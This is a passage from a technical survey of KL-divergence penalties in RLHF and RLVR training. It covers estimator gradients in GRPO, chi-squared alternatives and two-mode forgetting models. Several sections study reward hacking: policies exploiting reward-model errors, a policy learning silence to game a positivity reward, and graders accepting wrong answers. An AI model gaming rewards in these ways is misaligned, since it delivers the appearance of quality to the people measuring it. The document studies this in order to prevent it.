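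Light tails alone don't prevent over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers have observed over-optimisation in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for average ones. The highest scores then go mostly to average responses that the model overrates by chance. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works.

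### Responses the reward model has rarely seen

Chi-squared divergence limits the damage more directly. For any policy, the gain in average score over the reference is at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the scores under the reference. A policy with a small divergence therefore can't gain an enormous amount unless that variance is very large.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply a bound of this kind to the reward model's errors. A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses, but may be badly wrong about responses that were rare in its training data. They show that its error on the reference's responses and the chi-squared divergence between the two policies together bound its error on another policy's responses. They argue that KL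 is too weak a measure of this risk.

They recommend a penalty that adds chi-squared, defined as half the quantity above, to reverse KL. The reverse-KL term keeps every response's probability above zero, whereas chi-squared alone could cut some to zero. With the mixed penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under reverse KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. Forward KL has no such limit.

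One of their examples shows what this means. A baseline response has a true reward of 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. The remaining responses have a reward of 0. There is a reasonable chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then get their rewards the wrong way round. With n = 1,000, the best policies for this mistaken reward model are:

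| Penalty | β | Baseline response | Overrated response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL | 0.15 | 94.0% | 2.6% | 0.47 |
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 5.0% | 92.5% | 0.03 |
| Forward KL | 0.15 | 15.0% | 77.5% | 0.08 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.05 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.15 | 86.5% | 0.2% | 0.43 |

Training with a weak reverse-KL penalty lowers the policy's true expected reward far below the reference policy's 0.25. A stronger reverse-KL penalty fixes most of the problem, but the mixed penalty gets closer to 0.5, the reward for always giving the baseline response. Forward KL does badly at both strengths because it penalizes adding the overrated response so little.

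Huang and colleagues build the mixed penalty into a variant of DPO and prove that, with enough data, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference policy covers well. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the standard preference model, that rewards are bounded and that the family of policies contains the optimum. It applies to training on a fixed set of comparisons, though collecting new comparisons during training can correct some of the errors.

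They tested the method on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge how often its summaries beat a baseline. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, their method won 56.5% of the time and ordinary DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes at the same β, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and one pass, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. The mixed penalty is stronger than reverse KL at the same β, so these results mainly show that the method is less sensitive to poor settings than DPO, which did almost as well at its best setting.

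Forward KL may also behave differently in practice than in these calculations. Wu and colleagues cite work on diffusion models in which a forward-KL penalty reduced problems with unfamiliar outputs.

### A reference policy that only imitates people

The reverse-KL penalty for adding a behaviour depends on that behaviour's probability under the reference policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a reference policy trained by imitation won't necessarily give a tiny probability to behaviour people would never choose. Imitation training makes KL(people||reference) small, which mainly ensures that the reference policy covers what people do. It can still give some probability to things they never do, and if it does, a policy that copies it exactly has zero penalty but an infinite KL(policy||people).

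Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose an event occurs that never occurred in its training data. The data can't rule out the explanation that people behave normally until this event and then switch to maximising the reward. If describing the switch takes 30 extra bits, the imitator gives this explanation at least 2^-30 of the weight of the ordinary one. A policy that makes the switch then adds only about 30 log 2 ≈ 21 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it goes on maximising the reward. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

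No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model not trained with reinforcement learning. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the reverse KL to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The policy learned to say nothing, because the student then also tended to say nothing, and empty replies got a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the allowed KL, but staying silent after that added little more.

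GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%. If adopting a behaviour adds 10 nats of KL divergence, that behaviour has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher keeps silent in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. The result supports their claim that imitators assign too much probability to simple behaviour, but silence is much less dangerous than the behaviour their theorem concerns, and they tested only one reward.

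A forward-KL limit wouldn't solve this problem. Under a limit of 10 nats, a new behaviour could spread to 99.995% of conversations, no matter how rare it had been. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible explanations of people's behaviour. If the true explanation is among them, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. There is no practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model yet.

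### Does reverse KL keep a model safe?

Cohen and colleagues say that reverse KL ensures that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy remain very unlikely. Only responses with zero reference probability are certain to stay at zero, and language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability. For all other responses, the protection depends on the size of the divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, a response's probability could rise from 10^-20 to about 23%.

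The penalty also discourages good new behaviour. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without it. The policy trained with the penalty was much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, which supports the usual case for it. But when the reward model was designed to score unfamiliar responses cautiously, training without the penalty produced the better policy, even though that policy moved far from the reference. So distance from the reference is only a rough guide to where the reward model is wrong.

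In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They argue that exploitable errors often appear as sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the response changes the score a lot, and that penalising large gradients steers training towards flatter regions. Their method did better than a KL penalty in RLHF and stopped policies from exploiting a language model that marked mathematics answers. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and they don't show that the method avoids errors spread over a broad, flat region.

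A reverse-KL penalty can also preserve bad behaviour that earns reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a model small enough that every answer's probability could be calculated. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the grading program accepted one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, these wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers, averaged over the problems. The best policy under either KL penalty keeps this share unchanged, because all accepted answers earn the same reward.

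Without a penalty, the result depended on which mistakes the program accepted. When it accepted a different wrong answer to each problem, training reduced the share of these accepted wrong answers to 2.5%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to avoid a wrong answer on 63 problems also made that answer less likely on the one problem where the program accepted it. When the program accepted the same wrong answer to every problem, the share rose to 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. It rose much further under some other training settings.

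In the first case, adding a penalty with β = 0.3 returned the share of accepted wrong answers to its original level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Part of this loss comes from wrong answers that the program rejected, because a strong penalty keeps more of those too. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach.

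## Which divergence training code actually penalises

The theory so far assumes that training follows the gradient of the KL written in the objective. A language model has too many responses to sum over, so the code estimates the penalty from sampled responses. A formula can correctly estimate the value of reverse KL but have the gradient of a different quantity. The standard formula in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, has the gradient of forward KL.

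### Three estimators and their gradients

Take a single next-token distribution, and let r be the ratio π_ref/π for the sampled token (in this section r is not the reward). Most code uses one of three estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of k1 under π is the reverse KL by definition. The average of r under π is one, so k3 has the same average as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it varies much less between samples when the two policies are close. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL.

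Training needs the gradient of that average with respect to the policy's parameters, written ∇. Changing the policy changes both the value of k for each token and how often each token comes up, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π]

When a programmer puts k in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled token as fixed and computes only the first part. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the resulting gradient for each estimator. The one fact we need is that ∇log π averages to zero under π, because the probabilities always sum to one.

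- For k1, the gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero. The term adds noise but no penalty.
- For k2, it is −log r ∇log π. This is k1 ∇log π, the second part of the gradient for k1. The first part was zero, so this is the whole reverse-KL gradient.
- For k3, it is (1 − r)∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and multiplying by r turns an average under π into one under π_ref. That leaves −E_ref[∇log π], the gradient of KL(π_ref||π), which is forward KL.

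Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref||π) the "reverse" KL, the opposite of the usage here, so their statement that k3 minimises reverse KL agrees with this result.

Suppose the next token determines whether a proof uses algebra or geometry. The reference policy chooses algebra with probability 80%, and the trained policy has drifted to 99%. The gradient below is the derivative of the penalty term with respect to the log odds of choosing algebra, so a positive value means training pushes the policy back towards geometry.

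| Estimator | Value if the sample is algebra | Value if it is geometry | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.213 | −2.996 | 0.181 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.023 | 4.487 | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| k3 | 0.021 | 16.004 | 0.181 | 0.190 |

The true reverse KL is 0.181 with a gradient of 0.032, and the true forward KL is 0.429 with a gradient of 0.190. k3 therefore has the value of reverse KL but the gradient of forward KL. Its pull towards the lost option is six times as strong as that of reverse KL, but nearly all of it comes from the 1% of samples that choose geometry.

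Tang and Munos describe the forward-KL effect as incidental. The r − 1 term in k3 is there only to reduce the variance of the estimate. Multiplying it by any number λ would leave the estimate's average unchanged, but the gradient would become λ times the forward-KL gradient. With λ = −1, the estimate would still be correct on average, but training on it would drive the policy away from the reference.

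They tested this consequence in simulations with a hundred possible responses and random rewards. The policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the optimum under a forward-KL penalty, which we derived earlier with the constant Λ, and came closer as the number of samples per update grew. It did not approach π*, the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty.

### In the reward or in the loss

The older way to apply the penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues used, is to subtract βk from the response's score and treat the result as an ordinary reward. The code then computes only the second part of the gradient, E_π[k ∇log π]. For k1 that part is the correct reverse-KL gradient. For k3 it is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. In our example:

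| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| k3 | 0.190 | −0.158 | 0.032 |

With k3 in the reward, a geometric sample gets a penalty of 16β when it should get a bonus. Training therefore makes geometry even rarer, which raises the penalty the next time it appears. With k1 in the reward, the same sample gets a bonus of 3β. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient.

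### Whole sequences

The reverse KL between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the reverse KLs at each token, averaged over responses from π. An early token affects this sum in two ways, through its own divergence and through the text that follows it. Suppose the first token determines whether a proof is algebraic or geometric, and the policy has changed such that later tokens add 5 nats of divergence in algebraic proofs and none in geometric ones. The full gradient then pushes the first token toward geometry. A loss that adds up separate token-level terms lacks this effect, even if each term has the right gradient for its own token. Since π* is the optimum under the full KL, training with token-level terms is not guaranteed to approach it.

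The k3 loss also differs from the forward KL between whole responses. Tang and Munos show that it averages token-level forward KLs over text sampled from π, whereas the forward KL between whole responses averages them over text sampled from π_ref. In our example, the divergence after a geometric opening would have a weight of 20% in the true forward KL, but it has a weight of 1% in the k3 loss. The k3 loss therefore pulls the policy back towards starting geometric proofs, but once those are rare it does little to preserve the policy's ability to finish them.

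### Stale samples

Most training code generates a large batch of responses and makes several updates on it, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy, π_old. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* analyses how to weight each version of KL in this setting and concludes that GRPO's gradient is biased for the objective it is meant to optimise.

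Staleness also means that the gradient of k1 in the loss no longer averages to zero. Minimising k1 then lowers the probability of whatever π_old sampled, regardless of the reference policy.

The usual correction is to multiply the estimator by π/π_old. DeepSeek (2025) did this with k3 when it trained the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2. The average of (π/π_old)k3 over the old samples equals the reverse KL for every π, so its gradient is the reverse-KL gradient at each token. For fresh samples, where π_old equals π, the gradient for one sample is

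k3 ∇log π + ∇k3 = −log r ∇log π

The two terms in r cancel, so the π/π_old correction for old data also changes the penalty from forward to reverse KL, even when the data isn't old. If the code treats this ratio as a constant instead of differentiating through it, the gradient is still that of forward KL.

DeepSeek made the change to stabilise training. When the policy gives a token far less probability than the reference does, the original k3 puts a very large weight on raising that probability, which makes the updates noisy and can degrade the samples. In our example, one geometric sample contributes 18.8 to the gradient under plain k3 and 2.97 after the correction. The large weight DeepSeek removed also makes forward KL restore options the policy has nearly dropped.

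### Experiments with language models

Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β = 0.001 in the main comparison. At a given divergence from the reference, k3 in the loss and the correct reverse-KL gradient gave similar rewards, while k1 in the loss, which applies no penalty, gave lower rewards. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two KLs to behave alike. This is plausible, because if our policy had drifted only from 80/20 to 82/18, the two gradients would be 0.019 and 0.020.

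They then tested a case with a large divergence by training the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL between the two models, while k3 barely reduced it. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster than the token-level gradient did.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems, with fresh samples and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The outcomes largely follow the gradients:

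| Configuration | Gradient at each token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | None on average | Often unstable; for Llama, at three of the four strengths |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, with the best scores |

At β = 0.05, Qwen scored a relative 6.21% higher on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college science questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the margins were 15.94% and 3.65%. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat putting it in the loss alone.

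The two stable configurations also differ in whether the gradient includes later tokens, and the same β can restrain a policy much more under forward KL, so this result doesn't show that reverse KL is better than forward KL. Weaker penalties gave better scores throughout, so k3 may have scored lower partly because it acted as a stronger penalty. Shah and colleagues also found that Qwen's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward and that its forward KL from the reference was lower with k3 in the loss, which fits the directions of the gradients. They say that neither measurement explains the difference in scores.

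A repeat of the comparison used very stale samples to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Training was unstable when there was no penalty, when k1 was in the loss, or when k3 was in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. But when the same model was trained on fresh samples to predict the inputs and outputs of code, having no penalty worked best.

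### Disputes about placement

Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as the default. Zhang and Ba disagree, at least for long reasoning and for models that use tools. Putting k1 in the reward penalises each token for all the divergence that follows it, and they find that this doesn't help over a long response. They tested this on question answering with a search engine, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. WARP, a method with a whole-sequence KL, averaged 10.6% over seven test sets, against 31.2% for GRPO. But WARP is a separate training method, so the gap may have other causes.

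Zhang and Ba also propose estimators that have the right value and the right gradient at each token. One multiplies k3 by the ratio of π to a copy of π that is treated as a constant. This ratio always equals one, but differentiating it supplies the missing part of the gradient. Another estimator computes the KL exactly for the most probable tokens and estimates the rest from a sample. In their search experiments, replacing k3 with the forward-KL version of this estimator raised the average score from 34.8% to 42.3%. Both gradients had the same direction, so noise in the estimate can matter a great deal.

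Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, want the penalty to include later tokens but object to putting it in GRPO's reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and their log-ratios log(π/π_ref) are 2, 1, −1 and −2. With β = 0.001, the adjusted rewards are 0.998, 0.999, 1.001 and 1.002, which GRPO normalises to −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Any other positive β would give the same four normalised values, so the penalty strength has no effect on this group.

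This objection doesn't apply to Shah and colleagues' main experiments, because the algorithm in those experiments subtracts an average without dividing by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues do divide by it, but they add the penalty afterwards, giving each token the sum of the log-ratios from that point on. They report higher entropy and less drift than with the usual penalties in the loss. Their penalty is a reverse KL, so the higher entropy conflicts with Shah and colleagues' entropy result.

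When the penalty is in the loss, the normalisation also changes how strong the penalty is relative to the reward. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)) but does not change the penalty's gradient. The effective penalty strength is therefore β√(p(1 − p)), which is half of β on a prompt the policy solves half the time and about a tenth of β on one it solves 99% of the time.

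### Which recipes keep a penalty

DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by domain. DeepSeek found that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have none. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, as arguing against any penalty because penalties limit exploration and use memory. They also note that Prime-RL, a training library, appears to have removed its KL loss term. Lambert reports that the penalty remains standard in RLHF.

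Some researchers keep a penalty in RLVR for stability. Zhang and Ba found that a small one was necessary to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's weights. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of a response.

Few papers choose the direction explicitly. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception and offers both versions, using a loss equivalent to k3 for forward KL and k2 for reverse KL.

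### Checking an experiment labelled "reverse KL"

The value of β, the penalty's coefficient, is the first thing to check. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, includes the k3 penalty in its written objective, using the usual notation for reverse KL, but its table of settings lists a coefficient of 0.0. Its results are therefore not evidence about the effect of penalising either direction of KL.

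The penalty's effect also depends on the reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* trains its small models from scratch and measures the penalty from the policy that generated the latest batch. This limits how far each round of updates can move the model but doesn't keep it near its starting point. Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the policy's past weights as the reference. At their recommended setting, the starting model's direct share of that average halves about every 690 steps, so over a long run the reference does less to protect the original model's variety.

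Even if there is a penalty and the reference is fixed, we need to know the estimator, where it appears in the code and how old samples are treated to tell which divergence is penalised. k3 in the loss without a correction is a forward-KL penalty at each token, whatever the paper calls it. An experiment that replaces it with "forward KL" and finds more variety may have compared two forward KLs that differ in noise or strength. The mode-seeking nature of reverse KL is also a poor explanation for a model losing variety after standard GRPO training, because the penalty didn't have reverse KL's gradient.

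A plot of the KL during training won't show the problem. In our example, the logged k3 values would average 0.181, the correct reverse KL, even though the updates followed the gradient of forward KL.

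## Simulations and theorems on two-mode policies

When a distribution has only two peaks, we can write down the target exactly, follow training step by step and see which peak is lost. Several papers use such models to compare the two directions of KL. Reverse KL drops a peak in some of them and protects one in others, largely because the runs had different targets and the policy could not always reach them.

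### One target, two families

GX-Chen and colleagues fitted two families of distributions to a target with two peaks. The first was a single Gaussian with a trainable mean and variance. After 600 steps, the Gaussian trained with reverse KL covered one peak and the one trained with forward KL stretched over both, as textbooks describe. The second was a categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each of many small intervals. After 400 steps, it reproduced both peaks with either KL.

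They also ran reinforcement learning on a categorical policy over 100 tokens. The policy started uniform and trained for 3,000 steps with either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL penalty. When the rewards had two high peaks of different heights, each direction produced a two-peaked policy at some penalty strengths and a one-peaked policy at others. When all correct answers earned the same reward, neither direction made answers that were rare under the reference policy more likely than common ones at any strength tested, from 0.0001 to 0.25. These results match the target policies we derived earlier, so training reached its target in this small case.

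### A flexible family can still lose a peak

A categorical distribution is unusually easy to train because each probability has its own parameter. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) studies families that can represent two peaks but are harder to train. The target was a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and unequal weights. One of the families was a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. After training by reverse KL in two dimensions, the flow covered both peaks when they were 5 standard deviations apart, but only one when they were 6.2 apart.

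They then used a mixture of two Gaussians as the approximation, so that the family contained the target exactly. It could still lose a peak, in two ways:

- **Mean alignment.** Both components move to the same peak. This can happen even if the weights are fixed at their correct values.
- **Vanishing weight.** Both components start towards the same peak and one reaches it first. The other's weight then shrinks towards zero, and because the gradient on a component's mean is proportional to its weight, that component almost stops moving.

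When the peaks are close together, the shrunken component recovers and training finds the target. At moderate distances it recovers only after a long delay. Soletskyi and colleagues estimate that this delay grows like exp(R²), where R is half the distance between the peaks. Beyond a critical distance, the collapse is permanent. They conclude that the optimisation procedure causes this collapse, since the family is expressive enough to avoid it.

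Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, tested whether the approximation could avoid mode collapse if its components could widen. They used a 512-dimensional target with two peaks, 6 standard deviations apart and weighted 80% and 20%. Making the variances trainable didn't help. Even when the components started wide enough to cover both peaks, their variances shrank to 1 and both ended up on the same peak.

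Annealing did help. It first fits a flattened version of the target, made by raising the target's density to a small power, and then gradually restores the power to 1. Fogliani and colleagues started at 1/90. The components had to spend long enough on the flattened target to separate, and they still collapsed if the power started too high or rose too fast.

So a flexible family isn't enough to rule out mode-seeking. But these approximations started at random positions, whereas a language model usually starts as a copy of its reference policy and so already covers whatever the reference covers. The closest equivalent of annealing in RLHF would be to start with a strong penalty, where π* is almost the same as the reference policy, and weaken it gradually. This fits Dymetman's finding that a policy collapses much less at small β if it first trains at a moderate β.

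### An old mode and a new one

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that language models forget less after reinforcement learning than after SFT. This surprised them because they associate SFT with forward KL and reinforcement learning with reverse KL, and they expected mode-seeking to make forgetting worse. To explain the result, they built a two-peak simulation in which the policy already has one peak and has to learn the other.

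Chen and colleagues simulated responses as points on a line. The old mode, which represents prior knowledge, is a Gaussian centered at −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The new mode, which represents the task, is centered at 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The ideal policy puts 75% of its probability on the old mode and 25% on the new one. They measured how much the policy's curve overlaps each mode, on a scale from 0 to 1. They stopped training when overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps, and compared how much overlap with the old mode the policy had lost.

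| Policy | Loss of old mode, forward KL | Loss of old mode, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, starting on the old mode | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two Gaussians, one near the old mode | 0.12 | Almost none |

A policy with one Gaussian forgets slightly less when trained with forward KL than with reverse KL, as the usual intuition predicts, but a policy with two Gaussians forgets less with reverse KL. Chen and colleagues argue that the second case is more realistic because a real language model has many modes.

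Their explanation depends on where the samples come from. Forward KL uses samples from the target, and those from the new mode land where the policy has almost no probability, which produces a large penalty. The policy can reduce this penalty quickly by stretching its second Gaussian to cover those samples, and then by taking probability from the old mode. Reverse KL uses samples from the policy itself. Samples from the old component fall where the policy and the target already roughly match, so they change that component little. Samples from the other component fall where the policy and the target differ, so that component moves to the new mode while the old one stays in place.

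### Which target each run had

This explanation works only if the target contains the old mode, and Chen and colleagues describe their target in two ways. They say in the main text that they minimised both divergences with respect to the new mode, and in the figure captions that the samples for forward KL came from that mode. But in the appendix they give the 75/25 mixture as the target in both settings.

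We can partly settle this by calculation. If the single Gaussian had been fitted to the mixture, the best fit under forward KL would have a mean of −1.4 and a standard deviation of 3.0, and its overlap with the new mode would be only about 0.41. Under reverse KL, the Gaussian starts on the larger peak and would stay there, with almost no overlap with the new mode. Neither run could have gained 0.9 this way, so the target in both must have been the new mode alone. Both would then eventually have lost the old mode completely, and the figures of 0.64 and 0.70 describe how far they had got when they stopped.

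The target for the two-Gaussian policy in this run must have been the mixture, because the old component couldn't have stayed in place if training had minimized reverse KL to the new mode alone. The gradient on the old component's mean would then have been seven times as large as the gradient on the other component's mean, since the old component had three times the weight and was more than twice as far from the new mode.

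It is unclear what target the two-Gaussian forward-KL run used. If it was the new mode alone, the loss of 0.12 would have become total with further training. If it was the mixture, further training should have reversed the loss.

The reverse-KL target therefore changed between the two rows of the table, from one that excludes the old mode to one that includes it, so we can't credit the improvement to the policy's second peak alone. The two-Gaussian comparison also used different learning rates, 0.15 for forward KL and 0.01 for reverse KL. At 0.01, forward KL forgot less but failed to learn the new mode.

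The advantage of reverse KL also depended on distance. In the main simulation, the policy's second Gaussian started 3 units from the new mode. When Chen and colleagues increased this to between 4 and 6 units, the policy trained with reverse KL began to forget as well. Even at 3 units, the old mode contributes about 45 times as much as the new mode to the mixture's density at the Gaussian's centre. Most samples from that Gaussian therefore push it towards the old mode. Only the few that land closer to the new mode pull it that way, and there are even fewer of these at larger distances.

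### Theorems on forgetting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved theorems about the simulated two-mode setting, assuming the modes have equal covariance. They distinguished two kinds of forgetting. In mass forgetting, the best policy gives the old mode no probability. In old-component drift, the old mode keeps some probability but moves away from its correct position, so the model still attempts the old skill but does it worse.

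Let w be the share of its probability that the policy gives to the old mode. To study mass forgetting under SFT, they gave the policy perfect copies of both modes and trained only w, by forward KL on data from the new mode. They proved that this divergence increases with w, so the only optimum is w = 0. The gradient with respect to the log odds of w is

w − E_new[r_old]

where r_old is the probability, judged by the policy's own mixture, that a given response came from the old mode. If the modes are δ standard deviations apart, the average of r_old over new-mode data is at most ½√(w/(1 − w)) exp(−δ²/8). For w = 0.75 and δ = 6, that is less than 0.01. The gradient is therefore almost exactly w, and training keeps pushing w down.

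The gradient shrinks as w does, so the old mode disappears slowly. If we ignore the tiny second term and use a learning rate of 0.01, w falls from 75% to about 12% after 1,000 steps and to about 1% after 10,000. A short SFT run can therefore keep much of the old mode, even though fully minimizing the SFT objective would remove it entirely.

For reinforcement learning, they minimised the reverse KL from the policy to a mixture of both modes. The best policy is then the mixture itself, so there is no mass forgetting. They also showed that if the old component is already in the right place, only misassigned samples can move it. In one dimension with unit variance, the gradient on its position is

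w[ε_policy × (distance to the policy's new component) − ε_target × (distance to the true new mode)]

Here ε_policy is the average probability that the policy's mixture assigns an old-mode sample to its new component, and ε_target is the same quantity for the target mixture. Both shrink exponentially with the square of the distance. For a mixture with equal shares, the bound on ε_target is ½ exp(−δ²/8):

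| Distance between modes, in standard deviations | Bound on misassignment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.0056 |
| 8 | 0.00017 |

This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that reverse KL can train one component while leaving the other almost unchanged. The old component is less protected early in training if the policy's new component starts close to it, because ε_policy depends on the distance between them.

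Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that reverse KL converges exponentially fast once the policy is near the target. That result doesn't cover policies that start far away, so it is compatible with the collapses Soletskyi and colleagues observed.

### Direction or target?

The theorems compare forward KL to the new mode with reverse KL to a mixture, so both the direction and the target differ. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also supply formulas that let us change one at a time. Suppose the old and new modes don't overlap at all, and let v be the old mode's share in the target mixture p. Then

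KL(p||π) = v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w)) + v KL(p_old||π_old) + (1 − v) KL(p_new||π_new)

KL(π||p) = w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) + w KL(π_old||p_old) + (1 − w) KL(π_new||p_new)

In each line, the first two terms compare the modes' shares and the last two compare their shapes. Both divergences are zero when w = v and the shapes are right. If the old component already has the right shape, neither divergence gives a gradient that would change it, so protection against drift isn't unique to reverse KL either.

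If the target is the new mode alone, forward KL is log(1/(1 − w)) plus the divergence between the new modes, and it is smallest at w = 0. Reverse KL is zero-forcing, so it is infinite for any w above zero. The table shows all four combinations for a mixture with v = 0.75, assuming the modes have the right shapes.

| Old mode's share in the policy | Forward KL to mixture | Reverse KL to mixture | Forward KL to new mode | Reverse KL to new mode |
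|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | ∞ |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.69 | ∞ |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.29 | ∞ |
| 0% | ∞ | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Both directions of KL keep the old mode at 75% when the target is the mixture, and both discard it when the target is the new mode. The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in the theorems therefore comes from the target.

The direction of the KL still affects how strongly training counteracts the loss of the old mode. When the target is the mixture, forward KL penalises dropping a mode more heavily than reverse KL does. If the old mode has fallen to 1% of the policy's probability but has 75% in the mixture, the gradient pushing its log odds back up is 0.74 under forward KL and 0.056 under reverse KL. Chen and colleagues' mechanism favours reverse KL instead, because it concerns the shapes of the components while the policy is still learning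 the new mode. Training dynamics could therefore favour either direction, depending on where the policy starts and how long it trains.

### What replay changes

Replay, the practice of mixing old examples into training on a new task, also shows the effect of the target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction λ of the SFT data comes from the old mode, the best policy under forward KL gives that mode probability exactly λ. With 75% old data, forward KL would keep the old mode at 75%, the same as reverse KL to the mixture.

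Adding old responses to the model's output instead of its training data doesn't have this effect. Suppose a developer makes the combined system give an old-mode response a fraction λ of the time but trains on new data alone. The trained part of the policy still drops the old mode, so the only old-mode responses left are the fraction λ that the developer added.

For reverse KL to the mixture, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but makes training more reliable. If the old mode's share has fallen to 1%, about 53% of batches of 64 responses contain no old-mode response. If we instead draw a fraction λ = 10% of each batch, on average, from the old mode and reweight the samples to keep the average gradient the same, only about 0.06% of batches lack one. The weights never exceed 1/(1 − λ), or about 1.11, so the reweighting adds little noise.

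### Does reinforcement learning aim at a mixture?

The favourable result for reverse KL assumes that the target contains the old mode. In RLHF and RLVR, the reward, the reference policy and the penalty strength β determine whether the target contains that mode.

Suppose the reference policy responds in the old way 99% of the time and in the new way 1% of the time, and only new responses earn a reward of 1. For π* to be the 75/25 mixture of old and new responses, β must be about 0.29. Chen and colleagues used 0.05 in their language-model experiments. With a reverse-KL penalty, that value reduces the probability of an old response to about one in five million, so a policy that reached its target would forget the old mode almost completely. With a forward-KL penalty and the same β, the probability would be about 5%.

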